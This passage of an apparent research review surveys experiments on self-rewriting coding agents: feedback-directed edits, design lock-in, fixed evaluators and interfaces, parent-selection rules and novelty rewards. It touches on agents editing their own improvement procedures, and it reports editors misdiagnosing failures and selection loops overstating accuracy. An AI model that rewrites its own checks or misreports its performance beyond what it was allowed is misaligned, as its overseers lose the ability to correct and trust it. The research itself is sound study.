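The controlled experiments in He's paper gave the editor more direct evidence. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, answered reasoning questions by following written instructions called a playbook. After a wrong answer, the same model received the question, its own response and the correct answer, and revised the playbook. These edits changed written instructions rather than code.

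For each target question, the editor received either the failure on that question, another failure from the same category, or a failure from a different category. With Qwen3-4B, the repair rate on target questions was 20.0 points higher when the editor received the target failure than when it received another from the same category (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). With Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

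Another experiment used an agent that answers questions about a shop by writing short Python programs. The programs call a library of helper functions, and the editor could change both this library and a short guide. In some versions, the library contained planted bugs, such as a function that read only the first page of a customer's orders. The table gives results for edits restricted to one part of the playbook or library.

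| Failure the editor saw | Playbook: target repaired | Playbook: change on new questions | Shop agent: target repaired | Shop agent: change on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 69% | +1.8 points | 56% | +11.2 points |
| Same category | 41% | +1.6 points | 54% | +11.1 points |
| Different category | 31% | +1.9 points | 17% | +6.6 points |

For the Qwen3-4B playbook, relevant feedback clearly helped with the target but made almost no difference on new questions. For the shop agent, feedback on another failure from the same category helped as much as feedback on the target, because the two failures usually had the same cause. Feedback mattered for the shop agent, but comparing the target with similar failures shows no directedness, as the formula predicts when failures share a cause.

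Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, similarly found that when agents updated their memory, skills or scaffold, the updates often repaired the task that had failed but rarely helped with new tasks. Human reviewers found that between 25% and 53% of the updates they checked, depending on the model, system and benchmark, were based on a wrong diagnosis of the failure. Even when Zhao and colleagues kept only updates they had verified as correct, in four of five set-ups the agents did no better on new tasks than with no updates.

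#### Repairing one question and breaking others

Directed edits can also lower accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B revised a three-line playbook with no planted errors. Its revisions fixed the failed question it saw 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time, which is clear evidence that the observed failure steered the edits. Yet accuracy fell by 19 points, because the average revision fixed about 10 questions and broke about 44.

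Many of the broken answers were too long or in the wrong format. One line of the playbook told the model to reason briefly and to present its answer in a certain way. Revisions that kept this line lost 4.9 points on average, while those that rewrote it lost 26.0. The revisions may have differed in other ways, but losses were much smaller in a later experiment that put the output rules where the editor could not change them.

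An evaluator would reject most of these revisions even though they followed the feedback. A search that keeps only improvements would therefore tend to preserve such a line, whether or not it was the best possible.

#### Faulty rules that survived

Some planted errors survived even when the editor saw the failures they caused. One rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the answer key had "5". None of the 12 revisions prompted by such failures stopped the rule from causing them. In six of the 12, the editor wrongly stated that the model had not followed the rule, and two revisions made the rule firmer.

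The prompt had asked the editor to keep the format rules for final answers, which might explain this. But when a new prompt allowed the editor to change or remove those rules, only one of 11 revisions fixed the problem. The editor did better with a rule to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten. Five of six revisions restricted that rule, typically to questions that ask for rounding.

The shop agent shows a similar result for code. When the editor could rewrite the entire library and guide, 186 of its 357 working rewrites reproduced the existing agent exactly. When the instructions specified which part to change, the editor made substantial changes, and the gain on new questions rose from 4.4 to 11.2 points. Permission to rewrite everything was not enough to make this small model change much, even when it was given a failed program and the correct answer. Larger models may behave differently.

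### How much of the benefit comes from the failure itself?

Several experiments replaced relevant feedback with something less relevant. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) had a model write a new control program after each failed attempt at a simulated robot task. Within five retries, the model recovered from 68.3% of failures without feedback and 85.3% with advice chosen for the type of failure. Advice for a different type of failure worked just as well, at 86.1%, and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. Most of the advice was good guidance for the task, such as to grasp an object before lifting it.

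In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a prompt editor deliberately wrong answers. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of three benchmarks. They suggest that the rewrites mostly added general advice about format and method. Still, on two of the benchmarks, rewrites that used examples of the model's work beat rewrites from a plain request to improve the prompt.

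Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, separated the benefit of reading failures from the benefit of repeated trial and selection. A large model wrote notes for a smaller customer-service agent, tested them and kept the better ones. The agent made 70.3% of a set of decisions correctly without notes, 76.8% with notes written without seeing its failures, and 80.9% with notes written after seeing them. Trial and selection without access to failures thus produced about 60% of the gain. In both cases, the large model already had the rules the agent was supposed to follow, so the experiment does not test whether failures help a writer discover a rule. The notes based on failures brought no measurable improvement in complete conversations.

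Evidence from scaffold code gives more support to the idea that feedback steers rewrites. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent search for better scaffolds for a text-classification task. When the agent could read only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, the new ones it wrote had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Summaries of the earlier runs raised this to only 34.9%, but access to the full logs raised it to 50.0%.

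Feedback can therefore matter a great deal when the editor reads the raw logs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that writes the code works from a short proposal based on the log, and the weak result with summaries suggests that this step could lose much of the useful detail. But the two systems differ in many other ways, including their models and the number of logs available for each edit. Lee and colleagues also did not measure whether each change fixed the failures that prompted it, so their agent may have used the logs to learn about the task in general.

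Whether a failure gets repaired also depends on the kind of failure. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, studied scaffolds that return errors to the model and let it retry. On one reading test, retrying fixed 77% of the failures that had produced a visible error and 1% of the others. On a coding benchmark, the scaffold returned an error in at least 70% of runs, but retrying repaired at most 2% of them, because a bare test result did not show what to change. These were retries on a single task, but an editor that rewrites an agent has the same problem when a log records that a test failed without showing why.

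### Could this keep an agent near its starting design?

He did not measure the structure of the agents' code, so any link between these results and lock-in is an inference. If proposals depend little on the failure, they must depend mostly on the existing code, the prompt and what the model tends to suggest for a coding agent. Models typically suggest better file editing and repeated attempts, which can be added without replacing the existing loop. A failure caused by the loop would then be no more likely than any other failure to lead the model to replace the loop.

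The requirement that a child must work could then remove many of the larger changes. Suppose 10% of attempts are redesigns and the rest are small edits. If 15% of the redesigns and 55% of the small edits work, only about 3% of the working children would be redesigns.

Selection on scores could partly reverse this, because picking from the top of the range favours edits whose results vary widely. Suppose the small edits that work have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, while the redesigns that work lose 5 points on average but have a standard deviation of 15. About 2% of the small edits and 16% of the redesigns would then gain at least 10 points. Redesigns would make up about 17% of the edits that gain this much, which is more than their share of the attempts. Whether selection keeps a design from changing thus depends on how often redesigns work and how much their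 scores vary, and neither figure is available from the logs yet.

Test noise could worsen lock-in when a system builds only on the best version so far. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60%, but it scores 70% on a small set of tasks by luck. A child with a true rate of 65% will usually score lower on those tasks, so the system will reject it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe this as a possible form of lock-in. In their experiments, small models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a version only if it scored higher. The final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

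These loops also stalled because most rewrites did not improve on the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% did, depending on the model and task. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new test questions every round so that a lucky score could not carry over. The final gain was no larger, which suggests that lucky scores had not been blocking many good rewrites.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed to this problem because it keeps child agents that work, even when they score badly. An agent with a lucky score cannot block the others, but it still gets more later edits than its ability warrants.

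## Which parts stay fixed, and do they hold the rest in place?

People who build self-rewriting agents decide in advance what the agent may not change. If the fixed parts permit only certain designs, or steer every edit towards them, the code will stay near its template regardless of the model's own tendencies. On this view, the builders' choices keep the code close to the template, and letting the agent rewrite more of the system should allow the code to move further away.

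*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) makes a version of this argument about systems that revise written skills. Such systems fix how to diagnose failures, which edits to propose, how much effort each branch of the search gets and whether branches share experience. The paper hypothesizes that this is a main reason they stall, because they repeat the same style of diagnosis and have no way to revise it. Chen and colleagues report a similar objection, that a hard-coded improvement procedure is rigid where it most needs to be flexible.

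### What people usually fix

| Fixed part | How it could hold a design in place | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Every edit comes from a model with the same habits | All five founding systems |
| The evaluator | Designs that suit its tasks get the high scores | SWE-bench in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| The outer loop | It determines which versions get further edits | The archive and the rule for choosing parents |
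| The interface | Code that lacks the expected functions cannot run | The entry function `forward()` |
| The wording of the edit request | It can ask for one kind of change and rule out others | The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt |

Some of these fixed parts limit scores more clearly than they limit designs. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) divides a system into frozen weights W and an editable scaffold C, and derives an eventual ceiling V\*(W) on its performance. Rewriting C can improve performance for a while, but only changing the weights or the model's architecture can raise the ceiling. Many different designs could score below that ceiling, however, so frozen weights would have to limit variety in some other way, such as through the model's tendencies.

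The evaluator rarely inspects the code. Of the 45 systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed, 69% measure improvement against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an exact answer. That kind of evaluator cannot reject a design for its structure, although it can favour structures that do well on its tasks. A few systems let the evaluator change too. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together.

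A required function name is a weak restriction by itself. Gödel Agent kept the name and input of its `solver` function while replacing a language model with an exhaustive search. The wording of the edit request can be much more restrictive, since it can forbid large changes.

### An edit request that rules out redesign

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system whose prompt calls for "exactly one focused behavioral intervention". The editor must change as few components as the intervention needs to work, reuse existing interfaces where possible, and not "broadly redesign the agent". The prompt used to generate ideas also excludes broad redesigns, as well as tiny cosmetic edits.

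The reason is how ELITE decides what to keep. In each round, the model proposes seven changes, and the agent makes each one in a separate copy of the same parent. The agent doesn't test the copies on benchmark tasks, so it has no scores for choosing among them. Instead, it reads all seven, works out which changes are compatible, and writes those into one new child. Focused changes from a common parent are easy to compare and combine. If two copies had each replaced the main loop, fitting both loops into the child would take a good deal of extra work.

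The instructions for combining changes also forbid stacking several full passes of the agent or adding open-ended repair loops, and they require any new stage to replace or simplify existing work. These restrictions keep costs down, but they also discourage the additions that distinguish the best Darwin and Mendel agents from their seeds. They did not hold completely, since ELITE accepted one change that calls the agent a second time to review its own patch.

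Most of the published changes are modest repairs that the prompts asked for. In one run, the agent changed its shell tool to report whether a command had failed and to return very long output. In another, the agent replaced a model call that looked for tests with a routine that scans the files for them.

Modest changes were enough for a large gain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the average score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, which used results on those tasks to guide their searches, reached 86.7% and 88.3%. On two benchmarks that none of the searches had used, ELITE did better than both:

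| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 73.3% | 69.3% |

No task score guided ELITE's edits, so selection on a benchmark cannot have kept them modest. The instruction's ban on redesign could explain why they were modest, and so could the model's tendency to make small edits. Ren and colleagues removed several parts of ELITE to see which ones mattered, but they did not test it without the ban. The wording of the instruction made a large difference in the grid-world experiments, so the ban on redesign could also have a large effect.

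#### The checks a child must pass

ELITE replaces the benchmark with fixed checks on whether the code works. A new child must compile, load its tools and pass a few short test scenarios. In these scenarios, every tool call must have a matching result, messages must come in the right order and the run must stop within a limit. A program that sent twenty parallel requests instead of holding the usual conversation might fail such checks even if it solved tasks well.

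In one DeepSeek run, the checks rejected two of the seven combined children, one for the order of its tool calls and one for exceeding the call limit. An earlier set of checks rejected seven of 48 individual changes, but six of those were false alarms from a type check, so some working code was lost. Without any checks, however, the average score across the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the seed's 62.7%. A fixed interface may exclude some designs, but removing it here mostly let broken agents through.

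#### Requests that can change

The wording of the request can change. Liu and colleagues describe Promptbreeder, which evolves its task prompts together with the prompts that tell the model how to alter them. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) does something similar for an agent that controls a robot, rewriting the instructions for writing the agent's rules. Two constraints stay fixed: a rule may not contain numbers, and every fact about the robot's body must cite the measurement behind it.

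### Faults that text edits cannot reach

Another common restriction is to let an agent edit its prompts, skills and memory but not its code. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that this prevents the agent from fixing a class of faults. Code determines where a message goes, the order in which the program runs its checks and how it stores conversations. If the program sends a message to the wrong place, better instructions for the model will not correct this.

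Cai and colleagues list four further systems for deployed agents, none of which edits this code, as their own system, MOSS, does. They tested MOSS on OpenClaw, a large agent that serves users through chat applications, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the model. They used four office tasks on which the agent kept giving half-finished answers. Two were to check whether support tickets had met their deadlines, and two were to trace why restocking jobs had failed.

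MOSS traced the problem to how OpenClaw handled tool results. The agent often packed several lookups into one shell command, and the program returned the results merged, so it was unclear which result belonged to which item. The fix added a check that blocks such commands and a note that appears when a result covers several items. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 over three trials per task. One task averaged 0.90, but the other three stayed below the pass mark of 0.75.

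This shows that an automated system can repair the code of a large, deployed agent. It is weaker evidence that a text-only fix would have failed. The note is text for the model to read, and the check only steers the agent towards separate lookups. An instruction to look up one item at a time might have had some of the same effect, but Cai and colleagues did not test this kind of fix. They also measured the improvement on the same four tasks that had prompted the repair.

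The repair did not change OpenClaw's structure. It added 177 lines across three files, one of them a new test file, and deleted one line. MOSS also keeps much of its own procedure fixed. An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code, makes the edits in seven stages that follow a set order, and the user must approve the result. The process stops if a round ends with the verdict that no patch within the current program can resolve the failure, which is when a redesign would be most useful.

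### Making the editing procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent writes each change to its code, but a fixed procedure generates the instructions for what to change. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Hyperagents* that this procedure is a bottleneck, and they move it into the editable program. The half of their seed that makes changes receives the location of its code, earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and it may modify anything in the codebase.

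This freedom made little difference on coding tasks. After 80 rounds on Polyglot, the median score over five runs was 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 26.7% on the full benchmark. The original system scored 38.0% and 30.7%.

The fixed procedure mattered much more in other fields. Zhang and colleagues had agents predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, and write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are median scores on test tasks:

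| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the editing half fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents in full | 0.710 | 0.372 |

A procedure that people wrote for coding can therefore severely limit an agent in other fields. But rewriting the procedure by hand for the new field closed most of the gap, and the remaining difference between the last row and the hand-adapted system is not statistically significant. The zeros for paper review arose partly because the seed did not return its answer in the required format, so it scored nothing however well the model judged papers. Some of the later gain came from learning the format.

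#### What the agents did with the freedom

Once the editing procedures were free to change, they gained a program that tracks scores across versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one case, version 66 had begun to accept 94% of papers. The memory contained a note that version 55 was accurate but too harsh and version 64 was better balanced, along with a plan to combine the two. The plan was sensible engineering, but it still adjusted existing versions.

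The best sign of a wider search comes from the robot experiment. The agents trained on writing rewards for walking forward, and were then tested on writing rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. A robot can do fairly well by standing tall, but jumping takes it higher. The full hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often led only to standing tall. Zhang and colleagues show this difference in the agents' answers but do not compare the agents' structure.

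The main experiments kept the model, the tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues also report preliminary work in which the system improves that rule, and they consider this extension feasible.

### How many levels can edit themselves?

In a self-rewriting system, the first level is an agent that solves tasks, the second is the procedure that edits the agent, and a third would edit that procedure. Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang (2026) argue that existing systems get stuck at about two levels. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), they reason that a self-editing system must leave part of its editing procedure unchanged to remain stable.

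The concern about stability is plausible because, in earlier results, Gödel Agent sometimes stopped working after breaking its own improvement routine. But the figure of two describes how deep existing systems go, not a measured point at which self-editing breaks down.

Meta^n, the system that Kim and colleagues propose, goes the other way from *Hyperagents*. It never changes the improving operation, Ω, and applies it again and again to a growing stack of layers:

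L<sub>k+1</sub> = Ω(the code and logs of L<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>k</sub>)

Each new layer is a preparatory step that sets a strategy and a library of functions the agent can call. The system adds layers until they stop improving its score on validation tasks. *Dalek* (2026) contrasts hyperagents, which make the modification procedure modifiable, with Meta^n, which fixes the operation and applies recursion only to its input.

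Envisioning reports that Meta^n beat earlier systems on eight families of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are hard to solve with memorised methods, it scored above zero while Gödel Agent and OpenEvolve did not. The layers also took on different roles, such as choosing a strategy, storing algorithms or directing tasks to the right method, although no prompt had assigned these roles.

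If those roles reflect real differences in the code, a fixed editing operation can produce varied results as long as its input keeps changing. But the variation is limited, because Ω always writes a preparatory step and a library for each layer.

### A model that writes its own training templates

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model make proposals without a human template, updated its weights and measured how varied the proposals remained. The model proposed recipes for training data rather than scaffold code, but the experiment is directly relevant to whether removing fixed parts increases variety.

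Cheong and colleagues' work builds on SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. SEAL gives the model a passage and a human-written template, such as a request to rewrite the passage in a few ways. A copy of the model trains on that text and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Cheong and colleagues had the model, Qwen3-8B, write the templates as well. Each template contained an instruction for turning any passage into training text, plus settings such as the learning rate.

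The prompt strongly encouraged originality, instructing the model to "prefer high risk, high reward instructions over predictable low-reward ones" and not to follow its first instinct.

In each round, the model wrote five templates and used each to produce three sets of training text for each of 50 passages, which made 750 trials. Cheong and colleagues took the two most successful templates for each passage and trained the model to produce more like them. One version of the experiment gave the model no earlier templates, and the other gave it the two best and the two worst from an archive.

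People started that archive with four templates from the SEAL project, two good and two bad. One good template prompted the model for rewritten passages, and the other for a long list of implications. One bad template prompted it to repeat the passage word for word, and the other contained no instruction.

#### Accuracy

The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on 200 other passages. "Implications" and "Rewrite" are human templates that stayed the same throughout.

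| Round | Human "Implications" | Human "Rewrite" | Model's templates, no archive | Model's templates, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own templates peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human template. The initial 4.4% came from a learning rate so high that it damaged the model. Similar training failures then replaced the two bad examples in the archive, and the next templates used safer settings.

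Accuracy with the archive fell after round 2, but the loss of variety may not be the reason. "Rewrite", whose template never changed, also lost almost ten points over the experiment. In both cases, the training texts got shorter over the same rounds, so the model may have been learning to leave facts out.

#### Similarity

Cheong and colleagues compared the five templates within each round using embeddings. They rescaled cosine similarity so that identical texts score 1 and texts with a cosine of 0 score 0.5. They measured the similarity of the training settings separately.

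| | Text, round 0 | Text, round 4 | Settings, round 0 | Settings, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No archive | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| With archive | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Without an archive, text similarity had already reached 0.93 by round 2. With the archive, at least two of the five templates in the last round matched word for word, and another differed by only a couple of words. The identical settings are less surprising, because the archive prompt included advice to stay close to the settings of the best examples.

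The two versions settled on different forms. Without an archive, the model kept asking for metaphors, if–then statements and paradoxes. With the archive, it asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, a blend of the two good human templates. One of the first five templates already had this form before any training. The human examples in the archive seem to have influenced the result, but Cheong and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so chance may also have contributed.

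#### Why the templates became alike

The training step favours repetition. Choosing two templates for each of 50 passages gives up to 100 examples. If all five templates were equally good, each would supply about 20. A template that is slightly better on most passages could supply nearly 50, and the model would then learn to write more like it. Changing the weights removed variety in this case because the fixed training rule rewarded the model for imitating recently chosen templates.

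The archive should have helped by showing the model new successes, but the two good human templates never left it. Their recorded accuracies, 49.4% and 49.3%, came from SEAL's results. SEAL used a different model and added the original passage to the training text, which Cheong and colleagues did not do. Under their conditions, a shorter version of the implications template never reached 28%. A new template might therefore have failed to replace the one in the archive even if it was better when both were tested under the same conditions. The archive stopped changing after the first round, so it was in effect a permanent part of the prompt.

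Cheong and colleagues conclude that such an archive needs an explicit reward for novelty.

### Does freeing more parts produce more varied designs?

Nobody has yet shown that freeing a fixed part produces lasting variety in the designs. The results for MOSS, *Hyperagents* and Meta^n cover performance and include examples of what the systems wrote, but none compares the variety of designs before and after freeing a part. In the template experiment, freeing the model did bring variety at first, since a single human template has none, but most of it was gone within two rounds.

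The template experiment does not rule out the fixed parts as a cause. People chose the training rule that rewarded imitation, and they put the templates that the model blended in the archive. But human examples cannot be the whole cause, because the version without an archive still converged on a few forms of its own.

A direct test would change one fixed part and keep the seed, model and budget the same. ELITE would be a cheap place to start, since a ten-round run with DeepSeek took about five hours and cost about $8. Researchers could run it several times with and without the sentence that forbids a broad redesign, then count the distinct control structures among the agents that still work.

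## What moves an agent away from its starting design, and does moving pay?

Letting an agent edit more of its system has not yet produced lasting variety in its designs. Other remedies keep the same code editable but change which version gets the next edit, what evidence the editor sees, or how people divide a budget between runs. Most of them address the fact that a redesign often performs worse than the old code until it has had a few repairs.

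### When the first step lowers the score

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with the usual loop, and small edits to that loop raise the score to 52. An editor instead replaces the loop with a program that requests several solutions at once and picks one. The first version picks badly and solves only 44, but one more edit, which runs the tests before picking, would raise the score to 60.

Whether the 60-task agent ever appears depends on what the system does with the 44-task version:

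| Rule | What happens to the 44-task version |
|---|---|
| Keep a child only if it beats its parent | The system discards it |
| Keep everything, but build only on the best version | It stays in the archive and never gets another edit |
| Always build on the latest working version | The next edit starts from it, and a failed repair leaves the search there or lower |
| Draw parents with the Darwin Gödel Machine's weights | It can still become a parent |

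If the archive also held the seed, with five working children, and four childless agents that each solved 52 tasks, the last rule would give the redesign a weight of σ(−0.6), or about 0.35. The seed would have a weight of 0.08 and the four other agents 0.55 each, so the program would pick the redesign about 13% of the time.

The repair may also take several tries. If each edit has a 20% chance of fixing the redesign, the chance of success is 49% within three tries and 96% within fourteen. An archive keeps the old version, so the six-task drop does no harm by itself, but the repair uses up attempts that could have gone into small edits that bring gains sooner.

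Some evidence suggests that strict rules for keeping new versions lose good ones. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions from sixteen searches with a stricter rule, which kept a new version only if it raised the average success rate without losing much on tasks the current agent could solve. The original rules had kept the best version in fifteen searches, and the strict rule kept it in six. In some of those six, the best version was the seed. But the original rules also kept more versions, which made them more likely to include the best one.

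*RSI-Opt* (2026) evolves agents that design optimisers for training models. It keeps every valid child in its archive, including those that score below their parents. Its formula for sampling parents resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it compares each score with the archive's median instead of a fixed 50%. A weak first version therefore becomes less likely to be edited again as the rest of the archive improves.

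### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead judge an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their estimate pools every test that any member of the clade has taken:

clade estimate = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

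If each version in the example takes 100 tests, the redesign starts with an estimate of 0.44. After its repaired child passes 60 of its 100 tests, the estimate rises to 104/200, or 0.52, although the redesign is no better. The rule therefore helps a branch only after it has begun to recover, because until then the estimate is based on the redesign's own low score.

It still has a chance at that stage because the program allows for uncertainty. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent and edits the agent with the highest draw:

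draw ~ Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

The counts cover an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The Beta distribution gives numbers between 0 and 1 that cluster more tightly as the counts grow. With τ = 1, an agent that has passed one of four tests will, about 20% of the time, draw a higher number than one whose clade has passed 30 of 60. Once the first agent has passed ten of 40, the same rate, it does so less than 1% of the time. Raising τ also makes the numbers cluster more tightly, and τ increases during the run, so late redesigns get fewer chances.

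The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. It runs one task at a time, so an agent that keeps failing does not use up a full set of tests. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power between 0 and 1, has reached the number of agents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true value of each clade could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's ideal Gödel machine about which rewrites to accept. A clade's true value is the expected score of its best agent at the end of the search. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources, and that every edit uses the same amount. The pass rate only estimates a clade's true value.

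#### How well does the rule work?

The clade estimate correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent correlated with it at between 0.27 and 0.44. The final scores were closer. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley system solved 34, while the two older systems solved 32 and 30. The Huxley system also reduced processor time by a factor of 2.38, which is a clearer advantage than two extra tasks.

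Wang and colleagues tested the same idea in *Beneath the Surface*. They formed four groups of four finished agents and had each agent produce three children by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not have the most improved children in any group, but this would happen 32% of the time (0.75<sup>4</sup>) even if a parent's score had no relation to its children's improvement. They also measured improvement from the parent's own score, so the children of a parent that scored high by luck would seem to improve less.

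In a more informative test, they checked how often existing score-based selection rules would pick the parent whose children improved most. On banking tasks, the rules picked that parent 17.5% of the time with one scaffold and 8.8% with the other, below the 25% expected by chance. On coding tasks, the figures were 59.5% and 55.7%. Scores were a poor guide for banking but a fairly good one for coding, where the Huxley system was developed.

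The Huxley rule can return to a branch that started badly, but it does not take an agent's code into account, so a redesign has no advantage over a near-copy with the same test results. The evidence for the rule covers scores and computing time, but not how far agents move from the seed.

### Editing from more than one log

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley rule for choosing parents and changes what the editor sees. Liu and colleagues argue that a single failed task is weak evidence, because the failure may be an accident of that task. Their system has three ways to produce an edit, which they call operators:

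- **Clonal mutation** gives the editor one log of a failed task, as in the Huxley system.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** gives it two logs from the same agent on different tasks, at least one of them a failure. The editor looks for a pattern across them. (In biology, a reaction norm describes how one genotype turns out in different environments.)
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** gives it logs from two agents on the same task. If only one agent solved the task, the other is edited with the successful log as a guide. If both failed, the system edits the one from the stronger lineage.

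In hybridization, the agent under repair has to work out from the log what the other agent did differently, then write a version for its own code without copying the other's source. The system chooses at random among the operators for which it has suitable logs. It also favours testing agents on tasks that other agents have failed, so that more pairs of agents share a task.

#### Why comparison should help

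Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. An agent has many parts, each right or wrong, and solves a task only if all the parts that the task needs are right. After a failure, the editor picks one of those parts to fix. If it repairs a faulty part with probability s,

chance of a useful fix = s × (faulty parts among the suspects / all the suspects)

For example, suppose a failed task depends on ten parts, two of them faulty. An editor choosing a part at random picks a faulty one 20% of the time. If a second failed task shares four of those parts, including both faulty ones, choosing among the shared parts raises the chance to 50%. But if the two failures have different causes, the shared parts may all be sound, and the comparison misleads the editor. The proof that comparison helps assumes this does not happen.

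The model also leaves out the problem in the two-step example, where the score has to drop before it can improve. In the model, correcting a part never makes the agent fail a task it could already solve. The simulations based on it therefore cannot show whether comparison helps an agent leave one design for another.

#### Removing one operator at a time

Liu and colleagues ran the full system, the Huxley system and two reduced versions from the same seed on about 60 Polyglot tasks. They gave each system a budget of 200 tests.

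| Version | Clonal | Reaction-norm | Hybridization | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | – | – | 50.8% |
| Huxley | Yes | No | No | 77.9% |
| Mendel without hybridization | Yes | Yes | No | 74.6% |
| Mendel without reaction-norm | Yes | No | Yes | 79.7% |
| Full Mendel | Yes | Yes | Yes | 93.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both new operators contribute, because removing either one lowers the score by at least 13 points. But neither operator made a noticeable difference without the other. Adding only reaction-norm mutation gave a score about two tasks below Huxley's, and adding only hybridization gave a score about one task above it.

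The two operators may work best together, but the full system may also have been lucky, since cost limited the number of repeated searches. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead over the Huxley system was much smaller, at 78.3% to 73.3%, a difference of three tasks.

The Mendel agent's gains carried over to other benchmarks better than the Huxley agent's. The Mendel agent solved more SWE-bench Pro tasks than the seed did, while the agent that the Huxley system evolved on Polyglot solved 8 of 60, two fewer than the seed.

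These experiments measured the agents' scores but did not measure their structure. Better evidence seems to have helped the Mendel system choose useful additions to the existing design without broadening its search, since the winning Polyglot agent stayed close to its seed and the proposals in its run were more alike than Huxley's.

### Rewarding novelty

A more direct remedy is to reward agents for being different. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) represents each agent as a list of ones and zeros and measures its novelty as the distance to the most similar agents in the archive, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's "novelty bonus" only counts an agent's children. The paper's method then selects a group of parents by combining novelty with performance, and these parents share their experience to produce a group of children.

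The effect of such a reward depends on what the ones and zeros record. If they record which tasks an agent solved, the reward may go to agents that all have the same loop. Rewarding different structures requires a measure of structure, such as skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues suggest explicit steps to maintain diversity, but they also think selection might move a model away from its usual forms. They leave the question open.

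*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that evolves task programs and can revise its own search method during a run. While working on a GPU program for layer normalisation, a common step in neural networks, the agent gave programs up to 1.75 times the usual weight if their structure was far from the leader's. It then found that this bonus led it to use attempts on related families of programs while only the leader's lineage was still improving, so it replaced the bonus with a 2.5-fold weight on the leader.

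#### Asking for several different programs at once

Another way to get variety is to ask for it in the prompt. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a model return up to seven distinct rewrites of a task program in one reply. If three requests in a row bring no replacement in the archive, the system asks for two more rewrites per reply. If all three bring a replacement, it asks for two fewer.

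Yang and colleagues measured differences in code, but only by edit distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, two rewrites from the same reply were 0.39 apart on average, and only 1.9% of the pairs were near-duplicates.

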